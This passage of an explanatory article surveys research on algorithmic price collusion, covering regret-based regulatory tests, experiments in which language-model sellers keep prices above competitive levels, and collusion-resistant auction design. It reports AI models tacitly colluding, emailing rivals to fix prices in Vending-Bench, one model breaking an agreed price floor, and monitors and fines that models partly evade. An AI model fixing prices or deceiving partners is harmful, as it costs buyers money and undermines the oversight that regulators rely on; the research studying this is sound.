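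The random pricer itself has high regret. It earns 0.37, but it would have earned nearly 1 by always charging just below the learner's price if the learner had kept that price fixed. The learner would have changed its price in response, however. Regret leaves out such reactions, and here a seller profits by taking them into account.

The results change when there are more competitors. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) starts with N sellers whose programs are in an equilibrium of the repeated market, possibly at the monopoly price of 1. One seller then defects to a no-regret strategy, which represents a person setting prices by hand.

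Suppose the defector now earns c on average. No fixed price p would have earned it more, so its rivals' lowest price can have exceeded p in at most a fraction c/p of rounds. Adding this up over all prices shows that the average market price is at most c(1 + ln(1/c)). The defector must also have earned at least c before, since otherwise the original outcome wouldn't have been an equilibrium. Total profit is at most 1, so the lowest-earning seller had at most 1/N. If that seller defects, the market price is therefore at most

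(1 + ln N)/N.

The limit is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.056 with a hundred. The theorem covers any seller that earned no more than the median profit, and the limit for such a seller is less than twice these values.

The result fails without that assumption. Suppose one seller charges just under 1 and takes the whole market, while the others charge 1 and use threats to deter one another from undercutting. If the top earner switches to a no-regret strategy, it keeps charging just under 1, and buyers gain nothing however many sellers there are.

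Several defectors protect buyers better than one. With M defectors, the average price is at most about M/e^(M − 1), or 0.74 for two and 0.09 for five, whoever they are and whatever the other sellers do. But a single defector loses its effect if the other programs can adapt once they know who has defected. Collina and colleagues prove that the price can then return to nearly 1 in a market of any size, because the new equilibrium no longer has to keep a would-be defector's profit low.

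### Testing regret from sales data

Hartline and colleagues propose that regulators test for internal regret using the data that pricing programs record. A regulator wouldn't need to read the code or decide whether a program was punishing its rival. The test also wouldn't penalise sellers for moving their prices together when demand changes, as hotels do between weekdays and weekends.

They choose internal regret because a seller with private information can collude without having external regret. In their example, the two sellers would charge about 0.50 and 0.55 if they competed. One of them can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, which is also its rival's price. No single price would have earned it more, so it has no external regret. It does have internal regret, because it would have earned more by charging 0.60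 whenever it charged 0.66.

Sales data show only what happened at the price charged, so a program must sometimes try other prices and record the probability of each. If it charges a price 2% of the time, each sale at that price counts fifty times in the estimate. The regulator also doesn't know the seller's cost, so it uses whichever cost in a plausible range makes regret smallest. A seller with enough data and regret below a threshold passes with high probability. A seller whose regret is at least twice the threshold, even at the most favourable cost, fails with high probability.

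*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) presents a revised test that uses the highest internal regret compatible with the data. This test is at least as lenient as any other that reliably catches sellers whose regret doesn't vanish. The paper also shows that a rival can manipulate programs with only an external-regret guarantee into charging high prices, even when nobody has private information.

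Neither version can show whether a price is high because the seller's cost is high. In Nisan and Zerah's market, units cost nothing to produce, but if each cost 3, the competitive price would be 5. Two sellers can therefore agree to act as if their cost were 3, charge 5, and pass, provided the regulator finds that cost plausible. Even without an agreement, one seller can gain by slightly exaggerating its cost, because its rival's program responds to the higher price by raising its own. Hartline and his co-authors suggest that where a platform recommends prices, it could log the cost each seller enters and require prices that are competitive for that cost. A seller could still enter a false cost, but there would be a record of it.

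### Who would adopt such a rule

Sellers have little reason to adopt these algorithms voluntarily. If both sellers in the one-buyer market minimise internal regret, they earn almost nothing, and either could earn about 0.37 by switching alone to the random prices described above. Both sellers minimising internal regret is therefore not a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. Sellers who can choose their programs together can gain even more by picking ones that punish undercutting.

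A compulsory test would limit what sellers could achieve by choosing their programs together. If every seller has to show low internal regret at its true cost, even jointly chosen programs can reach only correlated equilibria of the market played once. Some markets, such as the one in Delgado and Moreno's model of electricity supply, have several of these equilibria, and sellers could pick programs that settle on the one with the highest prices. A test for external regret alone would allow the pattern of charging 4 and 20.

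Hartline favours banning all pricing algorithms except those without internal regret, according to Quanta Magazine. Aaron Roth, who co-wrote *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, doesn't know what regulators should do. "One way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb," he told the magazine, adding that this hasn't historically been illegal. A small shop whose program charges the same price all year could fail the test without colluding with anyone.

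## Language models as sellers

A Q-learning program may need hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on its prices. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can price sensibly almost at once because its training text covers a lot of business and economics. Its owner tells it what to aim for in ordinary words.

### Small changes in the instructions

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) let two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 compete for 300 rounds in the market that Calvano and his co-authors used for Q-learning. A unit costs 1, the Nash price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Each copy received both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next round. The copies couldn't message each other, and neither was given the demand formula or told that its rival was a program.

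The researchers compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs each. In both, they told the model to seek the highest long-run profit. In one, they added that it should avoid actions that "undermine profitability", and in the other, that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. With the hint about undercutting, prices averaged 1.69 and profit gain was about 0.55. With the instruction about profitability, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The hint gave the model no new information, because under either set of instructions it answered yes every time the researchers asked whether undercutting sells more.

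A shopkeeper could write either version without thinking about collusion. Adding that early profit is better than late profit, which should make undercutting more attractive, left the average price at 1.69. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the reminder about profitability, and found an average price of 1.79 and a profit gain of 0.43.

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues rewound runs to an early round, replaced a model's notes with a single sentence, and asked for a new price. A sentence about avoiding price wars raised the price by about 4 cents on average, and one recommending undercutting lowered it by about as much. So the notes influence the price, although only 239 of the more than 88,000 sentences in the models' plans mentioned price wars.

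The sellers retaliated only mildly in practice. In the later rounds, when one seller cut its price by 10 cents, the other then cut its own by an average of about 1 cent under the profitability instructions and 0.2 cents under the undercutting instructions. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments, but at face value the response is too weak to deter price cuts. A seller that cut its price from the monopoly level to 1.66 for one round would earn 22% more in that round and then lose only about a third of that gain. The estimated response comes from ordinary price movements, and a rival might react more strongly to a large cut. But the models may also be avoiding price wars that would not have happened.

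### From two sellers to five

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the number of sellers in the same market, again without letting them communicate. They used a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and told it to use a discount factor of 0.95. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

The reported prices are 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. But all four figures use the Nash price for two sellers as the competitive level, and the Nash price falls as sellers are added. The table instead uses the Nash and monopoly prices that the demand formula gives for each number of sellers. Its last column assumes that all sellers charge the average price.

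| Sellers | Average price | Nash price | Monopoly price | Increase over Nash | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% | 0.36 |

On this reading, groups of three sellers charged the full monopoly price, and groups of four raised prices by as large a percentage as groups of two. With five sellers, the lowest price in the final round, averaged across runs, was still well above the competitive level. The result for three sellers may be partly luck, because the monopoly price in that market is a round number.

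Keppo and colleagues also infer that collusion fails with five sellers from the fact that their prices never converged. Their test for convergence requires all prices to stay within 5% of the lowest for 100 rounds. The test gets harder to pass with each added seller, and pairs of sellers charging the Nash price pass it. Impatience doesn't explain the lower prices, because even five sellers could sustain the monopoly price with a grim trigger at any discount factor above about 0.62. More sellers probably just find it harder to settle on the same price without talking.

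### Sellers that differ

Keppo and colleagues then made the two sellers different. When one was patient and the other was told to care only about the current round, the average price fell from 1.80 to 1.62. It fell to 1.58 when one seller couldn't see its rival's past prices. Against a Q-learning program, the lower of the two final prices averaged 1.51 if the program had stopped learning and 1.58 if it hadn't. Pairing the model with a version less than half its size lowered the average price only to 1.78. The researchers conclude that most differences between sellers make collusion fragile.

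*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) seems to find the opposite. In each run, four sellers competed for 200 rounds without communicating, using the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with as little reasoning as each allowed. Each of the 11 line-ups had 20 runs. In the table, buyers' surplus is 1 at the Nash price and 0 at the monopoly price. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of its last 50 rounds.

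| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Buyers' surplus | Runs settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 | 19 |
| 4 Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 16 |
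| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 0.85 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 0.91 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 5 |

Profit gain averaged 0.31 in the mixed markets and 0.40 in the uniform ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding Gemini tended to raise profits above the average of the corresponding uniform markets, and adding Claude without Gemini tended to lower them. These effects are suggestive at best, because none remains significant on Lee's main test after correcting for multiple comparisons.

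The two studies disagree mostly because they use different baselines. Keppo and colleagues compare a mixed pair with two patient sellers, while Lee compares a mixed market with the average of the uniform markets it combines. With DeepSeek, two patient sellers charged 1.80 and two impatient ones 1.47, which averages 1.64, and the mixed pair charged 1.62. The mixed pair charged less than the patient pair because one seller was impatient, and the difference between the sellers added little. In a smaller test with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, however, the mixed pair charged 2.00, well above the average of 1.68 for its two uniform pairs. The effect of unequal data is harder to judge without a pair in which neither seller can see the other's prices.

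So a regulator shouldn't count on a variety of suppliers to keep prices down. Prices were close to the Nash level in the market with one of each model, but the GPT seller may be the reason, since markets with GPT rarely settled whatever other models they included. A market with only the other three models would show whether variety itself helped.

The all-GPT market shows why profit gain is a poor measure of buyers' losses. Its sellers earned less than they would have at the Nash price because they charged so much that customers stopped buying, yet buyers were worse off than under a cartel.

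### Who raises the price and who profits

Every Gemini seller in Lee's experiment opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both above the monopoly price of 2.05. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models almost stopped changing them. Markets with Gemini tend to end up expensive because its prices start higher and are still higher when they stop falling.

When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, but profit gain, measured separately for each model, was 0.59 for Gemini and 0.87 for DeepSeek. Across all the pairings, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini, and GPT. When Fish and colleagues gave two GPT-4 sellers different instructions, the seller given a hint about undercutting also charged less and earned more.

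Firms outside a cartel have the same advantage in the theory of price leadership. If two of the four sellers raise their prices together from the Nash level to 1.42, the most profitable level for the pair when the others don't react, their joint profit rises by 4%. Each of the other two earns 17% more without changing its price. An investigation that looks for the firm that raised prices first may therefore find one that gained little from the increase.

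Keppo and colleagues call their larger model the leader and the smaller one its follower, but in the run they examine, the smaller model was the leader in Lee's sense. The larger model did better by undercutting it, and charged less in the early rounds too, averaging 1.82 against 1.89.

The undercutting persisted because the models seldom cut their own prices in response. After round 30, a Gemini seller that had been undercut lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller did so 18% of the time. Many of these undercuts were probably only a cent or two, so they don't show how the models would respond to a large one. If the models also ignored a large undercut, a single seller could raise its profit by 77% by undercutting the monopoly price. High prices in these markets may last simply because no seller tries a large cut.

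A high opening price can't be the whole explanation, however. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, two copies of a small DeepSeek-R1 model began within 5 cents of the Nash price. Their prices still averaged 1.67 over 300 rounds, with a profit gain of 0.44. Adding random noise to the market didn't reduce collusion.

### Dividing a market

Sellers can also collude by dividing a market between them. Lin and co-authors (2024) had two OpenAI models choose how much to produce of two goods, without communicating. One firm could make the first good for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were the reverse. *Institutional AI* repeats the experiment with newer models. In all ten reported runs, each firm soon dominated the good it could make more cheaply. A typical split was 80 units to 5.

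This specialisation may not have harmed buyers, although it looks like a cartel. The price of each good is 100 minus half of its total output, so the 85 units produced in the typical split sell at 57.5. In the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, the firms would make 47 and 27 units and the price would be 63.3. A cartel would have the lower-cost firm make 60 units and charge 70. Buyers therefore paid less than they would have in equilibrium. Specialising lowered the firms' production costs, but they produced so much that their joint profit was about the same as in equilibrium.

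*Institutional AI* tested two remedies on models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, pairing models from the same maker and from different makers. Each condition had 90 runs. Without any rules, 50% of runs ended in severe market division, meaning that firms specialised, or single firms dominated the market for a good, far more than they would in equilibrium. Banning collusion and market division in the models' instructions lowered this only to 44%. The share fell to 5.6% when a monitoring program could issue warnings, take 35–100% of a firm's profit for the round, and suspend repeat offenders.

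The threat of a fine alone wasn't enough. The program imposed 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning or penalty. The program reacted to the same signs of specialisation and dominance that the researchers used to measure collusion, so firms could appear less collusive without charging less. Since Lin's firms divided the market at a low price, it would be useful to know what buyers paid under the fines.

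### Telling models not to collude

Written bans have had very different effects in price competition. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, the sellers' average price dropped from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost and far below the competitive price. Either seller could have more than tripled its profit by raising its price alone. In *Institutional AI*, the written ban worsened market division by GPT-5 Mini.

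*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports that telling sellers run by a small DeepSeek model to avoid collusion raised the average price from 1.67 to 1.90 and lowered profit gain to 0.19, leaving both buyers and sellers worse off. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 responded better to such instructions. Telling the DeepSeek sellers that someone would monitor their behaviour and reasoning lowered the price to 1.57. Fines imposed by another copy of the model acting as a warden lowered it only to 1.64, probably because they took just a few percent of profits.

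### Testing models before they set prices

Because instructions are unreliable, *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes requiring reasoning models to pass behavioural tests before they make market decisions. Firms would have to show that their models compete in situations like those they will be used in. The tests would stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers couldn't train models to pass them.

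The steering experiment in the opening section is part of the case for testing behaviour. Altering the model's internal activity varied its profit gain from 0.01 to 0.78, but none of seven language models could reliably detect the difference in its written reasoning.

Lee's results suggest that such a test would be hard to design. A market of four Claude sellers had a profit gain of 0.79, but a market of two Claude and two GPT sellers had almost the lowest gain. Four sellers can be drawn from four models in 35 combinations, and from ten models in 715. The test would also have to cover the owner's instructions, since a single sentence in them made a large difference with GPT-4.

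Developers might do better to change the model itself. The internal adjustment that brought two sellers' prices close to the Nash price also worked with three sellers, and with larger models from another family. It was less effective when only some sellers had it, so it would work best if every seller were required to have it.

### Sellers that can send messages

Models that can communicate have made explicit price-fixing deals. Andon Labs, an AI testing company, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a model manages a vending machine business for a year. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

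In a contest reported in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 competed against Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Opus 4.6 told a rival about its coordination with GPT-5.2 in a message quoted in the magazine *Inc.* Futurism reported that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that Opus 4.6 wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that a later Anthropic model still joined price cartels, but less than its predecessors did.

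A contest in July 2026 had three sellers: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody should sell for less than $2.15, and the others agreed. Sol then cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). The cut made Sol the cheapest seller and reduced its margin per bottle by less than 2%.

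TechFeed reports that Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) puts Opus 5 first with $11,182, a figure from runs in which it had no competitors.

The agreement on a price floor is what the theory calls a joint deviation, and coalition-proofness would disregard it because of Sol's price cut. The sellers could also make side payments by transferring money to one another. But a single contest can't show how often models keep such agreements, and without a Nash price for this market, it isn't clear how much of the $2.15 was due to collusion.

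### Measuring what a coalition could gain

In the experiments without communication, each seller chose its prices separately, so the high prices are not joint deviations in the strict sense. Copies of the same model come closest to a joint deviation, since they may make the same choice at the same moment. For example, all the Gemini sellers opened at 3.00. But in the four runs where they kept that price, each earned less than half of its Nash profit, so a coalition would have had no reason to choose it.

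None of these studies measures what a coalition could gain by deviating, but the gain within a single round can be calculated from the demand formula. In the table, all four sellers start at the same price, and a coalition then picks the best new prices for its members while the others keep theirs. Each entry is the coalition's new joint profit as a multiple of its old one.

| Sellers in the coalition | Starting at 1.33 (Nash) | Starting at 1.63 (Keppo's four sellers) | Starting at 2.05 (monopoly) |
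|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 1.21 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 2.47 | 1.35 | 1.00 |

The starting point is an α-approximate k-collusion equilibrium, where α is the largest entry in the first k rows. At the price the four DeepSeek sellers reached, no coalition could gain more than 35% by deviating. At the Nash price, all four sellers together could gain 147%, and at the monopoly price, a single seller could gain 77%. As with the MASE, the DeepSeek sellers' price leaves coalitions less to gain by deviating than the Nash equilibrium does, but it is worse for buyers.

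These figures leave out how the other models would react in later rounds. Researchers could measure those reactions by rewinding a run, as Fish and colleagues did. They would then give one program control of the coalition's prices, leave the other sellers' models in place, and compare the coalition's discounted profit with its profit in the original run. Four sellers can form only 15 coalitions, counting single sellers, so researchers could test them all. Returning control to the members' own models afterwards would show whether they kept to the new prices or, like Sol, undercut them. The runs would also show how much each deviation cost buyers.

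## Auctions and coalitions of bidders

A coalition of bidders is called a bidding ring. In most auctions the bidders are buyers, so a ring pushes the price down and the seller loses. When a firm or a government buys through an auction, the bidders are suppliers, so a ring pushes the price up and the buyer loses. *Bidder collusion* (2006) describes collusion by bidders as "probably the most serious practical threat to revenue". An auctioneer can write the rules of the auction, an option that shoppers facing a cartel don't have.

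### Safe against one bidder, but not against two

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays if it wins, so no bidder acting alone can do better than to bid its true value. If three bidders value an item at 10, 8 and 5 and bid those amounts, the first wins, pays 8 and gains 2.

If the top two bidders form a ring, the second stays away, the price falls to 5, and the first gains 5 instead of 2. The first can share the extra 3 with the second. If they can't pay each other, they can toss a coin for the right to bid, and the winner bids 10. The first bidder then expects to gain 2.5 instead of 2, and the second 1.5 instead of nothing.

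This ring needs no enforcement, because the member who stays away would have to pay 10 to win. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, the ring would have to win with a bid just above 5 to get the same discount. The member who was meant to stay away could then win by bidding 6. Theory therefore suggests that this kind of ring is harder to sustain in that format.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction extends the second-price rule to several items. It allocates the items to maximize the total value that bidders report, and charges each winner the value that the other bidders lose because of its participation. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, trace the idea to William Vickrey's 1961 work. As in a second-price auction, a bidder acting alone can do no better than bid truthfully.

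Suppose bidder A values a pair of items at 10 and has no use for just one, while B and C each want one item and value it at 3. If all bid truthfully, A wins and pays 6, the total value B and C would have received if A had not taken part. But if B and C each bid 10, they win and pay nothing. Without B, the other bidders' highest reported total would be 10. With B, C's bid alone still gives them 10, so the rule charges B nothing. The same is true for C. If B had bid 10 while C bid truthfully, B would have paid 7 for an item it values at 3.

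| Ring | Ring's gain | Seller's loss | Other bidders' loss | Total value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction, top two | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Second-price auction, all three | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| VCG auction, B and C | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| VCG auction, all three | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

B and C each gain 3 without side payments, and neither can gain more by changing its bid afterwards. Truthful bidding is therefore a Nash equilibrium here but not a coalition-proof one, unlike the competitive outcome in the Cournot market. A single bidder who wanted both items could also submit both bids by entering under two names.

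The ring's bids mimic a case in which the auction does badly even when bidders are honest. If B and C really valued the items at 10 each, the seller would get nothing, although it would have got 10 if only A and B had taken part. *Ascending Proxy Auctions* notes that when the goods are not substitutes, VCG revenue can fall as more bidders join, and bidders can profit by bidding under false names.

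*Collusion in VCG Path Procurement Auctions* (Bachrach, Key and Zadimoghaddam, 2010) studies a buyer that needs a route through a network whose links belong to different firms. Suppose one route has two links that cost their owners 3 each, and a rival's direct link costs 10. VCG pays each winner the most it could have asked for and still won, which is 7 each. If both winners claim a cost of zero, each receives 10, and the buyer pays 20 for a route that costs 6. If the rival joins the coalition and asks for a very high price, the payments rise further. The paper shows that some coalitions can extract any amount the buyer is willing to pay.

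### What it costs to rule out rings

Auction designers often ask for group strategy-proofness, which means that if a coalition's false bids benefit one member, they must hurt another. *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents* (Goldberg and Hartline, 2004) shows that this protection can fail when members can pay one another. In its example, a digital product costs $100 to make, and the seller serves the largest group whose members are all willing to pay an equal share of the cost. One customer values the product at $0.99, 98 value it at $1 and one at $100. If everyone bids truthfully, only the last customer gets the product and pays the full $100. If the first customer bids $1 instead, everyone gets it for $1. The first customer loses a cent and the last gains $99, so both benefit if the last pays the first a small bribe to overbid.

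Goldberg and Hartline therefore propose a stricter condition. A rule is t-truthful if no coalition of up to t bidders can raise its total payoff by bidding falsely, whatever the other bidders do. Truthful bidding is then an exact k-collusion equilibrium with k = t. They prove that for bidders who care only about whether they win and what they pay, even 2-truthfulness leaves only posted prices. The seller must make each bidder a take-it-or-leave-it offer that doesn't depend on anyone's bid. The proof considers two bidders, i and j:

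1. If i raises its bid slightly above its true value, it loses at most the size of the increase times the resulting rise in its chance of winning.
2. Bidder j can't gain more than i loses, or the two would collude.
3. A large increase in i's bid can be split into m equal steps. The rule must work for every possible value of i, so step 2 applies to each step as if i's true value were where that step begins. Adding up the steps, j gains at most 1/m of the whole increase.
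4. Since m can be as large as one likes, j gains nothing. The same argument for a falling bid shows that j loses nothing either. So i's bid can't affect j's payoff.

Posted prices withstand coalitions of any size, so allowing larger coalitions changes nothing. But a seller who must fix prices before seeing any bids can lose a lot of revenue. If there are unlimited copies and buyers' values lie between 1 and h, in the worst case the seller earns at most 1/ln h of what the best single price would earn, or about 22% when h = 100. With a limited number of items, posted prices can't guarantee any fixed share of the highest possible total value, because prices low enough to attract a lone interested bidder would attract more buyers than there are items when many bidders are interested.

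The condition also rules out some harmless collusion. Suppose a seller offers one item at a price of 7, first to a bidder who values it at 8 and then, if that bidder declines, to one who values it at 10. The second bidder could bribe the first to decline, raising the pair's total gain from 1 to 3. The seller would still receive 7, and the item would go to the bidder who values it more.

Goldberg and Hartline get better results by requiring t-truthfulness only with high probability. When copies are unlimited, their auction counts the bids above each candidate price, rounds the counts down to a randomly placed scale, and picks the price with the highest estimated revenue. Two colluders can change a count by at most two, and rounding usually removes that change. If the scale doubles at each step and 1,000 bids exceed a price, a pair has about a 0.6% chance of being able to change the rounded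 count, compared with 58% for ten bids. If the candidate prices also double at each step, revenue is always at least a quarter of what the best single price would earn.

More recently, in *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information*, Kudva and Aswani (2025) looked for auctions of identical items that still produce good revenue and total value when only some bidders collude. In their setting, colluders can exchange items as well as money.

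### Limiting what a coalition can change

Core-selecting auctions prevent the ring of B and C by choosing a result for which, judging by the reported values, no group of bidders could offer the seller a better deal. If B and C each bid 10, they must pay at least 10 between them, since otherwise A could offer the seller more. The items are together worth only 6 to them, so the ring loses at least 4.

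However, a bidder may then want to understate its value. If B and C each valued an item at 10, each could bid less so that the other paid more of the 10. *Core-Selecting Package Auctions* (Day and Milgrom, 2007) finds that the core-selecting auctions that charge the least give the strongest incentives for truthful bidding. *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (2025) refines these auctions by using what the auctioneer already knows about bidders' possible values.

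Core-selecting auctions can't stop a ring from lowering the price by keeping some of its members out of the bidding, because the core is calculated from the values that bidders report. For example, a second-price auction for a single item is core-selecting. If the second-highest value is 8 and the third-highest is 5, the top two bidders can cut the price from 8 to 5 by agreeing that the second-highest bidder won't bid.

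Another approach limits how much any bid can affect the outcome. A randomised auction is ε-differentially private if changing one bid multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. Changing k bids therefore multiplies it by at most e^(kε). McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, pointed out that this limits what coalitions can gain. If payoffs depend only on the outcome and are never negative, k bidders who change their bids together can multiply their expected total payoff by at most e^(kε), so truthful bidding is an α-approximate k-collusion equilibrium with α = e^(kε). With ε = 0.01, α is about 1.02 for a pair, 1.11 for ten bidders and 2.72 for a hundred.

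The privacy limit also protects people outside the coalition. With ε = 0.01, ten bidders can't reduce the seller's expected revenue by more than about 10%, even if they are willing to lose money. But each bid must then have almost no effect on the outcome. With three bidders, the auction would be little better than a lottery, since changing all three bids could alter a bidder's chance of winning by only about 3%. The method is better suited to choosing one price for thousands of customers.

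Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, state a more general condition for markets in which AI agents hire and pay one another without a central platform. A mechanism is (τ, B)-collusion-resistant if, for every coalition C of up to τ participants and every joint strategy in a declared class,

E[total payoff of C if it deviates] − E[total payoff of C if it does not] ≤ B.

Everyone outside C is assumed to follow the intended strategy. At the values in the first example, the second-price auction satisfies the condition with B = 0 for single bidders, 3 for pairs and 8 for all three. A designer who doesn't know the values needs a much larger B, because if values can be anything up to 100, a pair could gain the full 100.

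A small bound B limits the coalition's gain but not the harm to others. In the VCG example, bidders B and C gain 6, while A and the seller lose a total of 10. The declared class of strategies also matters, because a limit proved for false bids may not cover a ring that also enters under extra names. According to Sun and colleagues, auctions designed to withstand false names achieve only τ = 1 and B = 0. They stop one participant from profiting by posing as several, but guarantee nothing against collusion among separate participants.

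### Dividing a ring's gains

A ring that can profit must still agree on how to share the money. Bachrach, Zadimoghaddam and Key (2011) treat this as a cooperative game, in which the worth of each group is the most its members can earn by coordinating their bids. They assume that ring members know everyone's values and can make binding agreements.

In the second-price example, the first bidder can earn 2 alone, 5 with the second, 2 with the third, and 10 with both. Groups without the first bidder earn nothing. The Shapley value is one way to share the 10. It gives each member its average contribution over all the orders in which the ring could assemble. The three bidders then receive 5.17, 3.17 and 1.67, so even the third bidder, who had no chance of winning, is paid for staying away. This division is in the core, because no smaller group could earn more by leaving.

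This ring is more stable than a Cournot cartel, where a seller that leaves can profit from the others' reduced output. If the third bidder leaves the ring, the other two outbid it and it earns nothing. If values were not known, though, the third bidder could demand a larger share by claiming that it valued the item at 7.

Bachrach proved in 2010 that a ring of colluding bidders in a VCG auction of identical items can always divide its gains so that no group would do better by leaving. Bachrach and colleagues show in their work on procurement that a ring of network owners sometimes has no such division (its core is empty), even though the ring profits as a whole. Computing how much a coalition can gain is also NP-complete in general. This instability may not save the buyer much money, since a group that leaves the ring can form a smaller one.

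### Programs that learn to bid low

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, had two Q-learning programs bid against each other a million times for items worth 1 to each of them. The programs could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and in the Nash equilibrium both would bid 0.95. Each program kept one estimate of each bid's value and no record of its rival's behaviour, so it couldn't learn to punish particular bids. Over 1,000 experiments, the seller's average revenue per auction was 0.95 in second-price auctions but 0.24 in first-price auctions. In the first-price auctions, the bidders gained about 79% of the difference between Nash and fully collusive profits.

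Banchio and Skrzypacz trace the difference between first-price and second-price auctions to what happens after one program outbids the other. In a first-price auction, the winner saves money by lowering its bid until it is just above its rival's. Suppose both bid 0.30 and one then tries 0.35. The other starts losing and experiments until it also settles at 0.35. Both now win as often as before but pay more. Their old estimates of the payoff from bidding 0.30 are still higher, so they drift back to it. In a second-price auction, the winner's own bid doesn't affect the price it pays, so it gains nothing by lowering its bid.

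The researchers also tested whether bids were low only because the programs had stopped experimenting too early. Bids stayed low in a run of 100 million first-price auctions in which the programs never stopped experimenting. The programs moved among several low bids without settling on any of them, so their behavior is not an equilibrium to which theorems about coalitions could apply. The theory of repeated auctions suggests the opposite ranking of the two formats for bidders who take turns winning, because taking turns requires a discount factor of about 0.62 in first-price auctions but almost no patience in second-price ones.

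Bids rose nearly to the competitive level when the auctioneer told both bidders the lowest bid that would have won, because the programs could then update their estimates for every bid. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it switched its display-advertising auctions from second-price to first-price. But Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that sharing it could backfire with programs that remember past bids, because it would also help them monitor each other.

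Pairing different algorithms can raise bids too. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) reports significantly higher bids in first-price auctions when a Q-learning program faced Exp3, a standard no-regret algorithm, than when it faced a copy of itself.

It is doubtful how far these results apply to real advertising. Rawat (2023), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, points out that bidding systems on the major platforms mostly spread a fixed budget over many auctions instead. In simulations that varied many settings at once, the auction format made almost no difference when the bidders were Q-learning programs with constant values. Second-price auctions earned more with contextual bandits, which are programs that learn which bids work in which circumstances, while first-price auctions earned more with bidders that managed budgets.

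The number of bidders had a more consistent effect. Revenue was higher with more bidders for all three types of program, by 11–29% of average revenue in most of the experiments. Rawat also warns that programs managing a budget bid low to make their money last, which can look like collusion in auction data. An auctioneer who responded by switching from first-price to second-price auctions would lose revenue.

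### Language models on a trading floor

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, had language models play five sellers and five buyers of metal. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. In each of 30 rounds, the exchange matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices and set the price halfway between them. They ran ten sessions in which the sellers could message one another and ten in which they couldn't, all with GPT-4.1.

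| | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Average trade price | $90.52 | $87.71 |
| Sellers' total profit | $451 | $613 |

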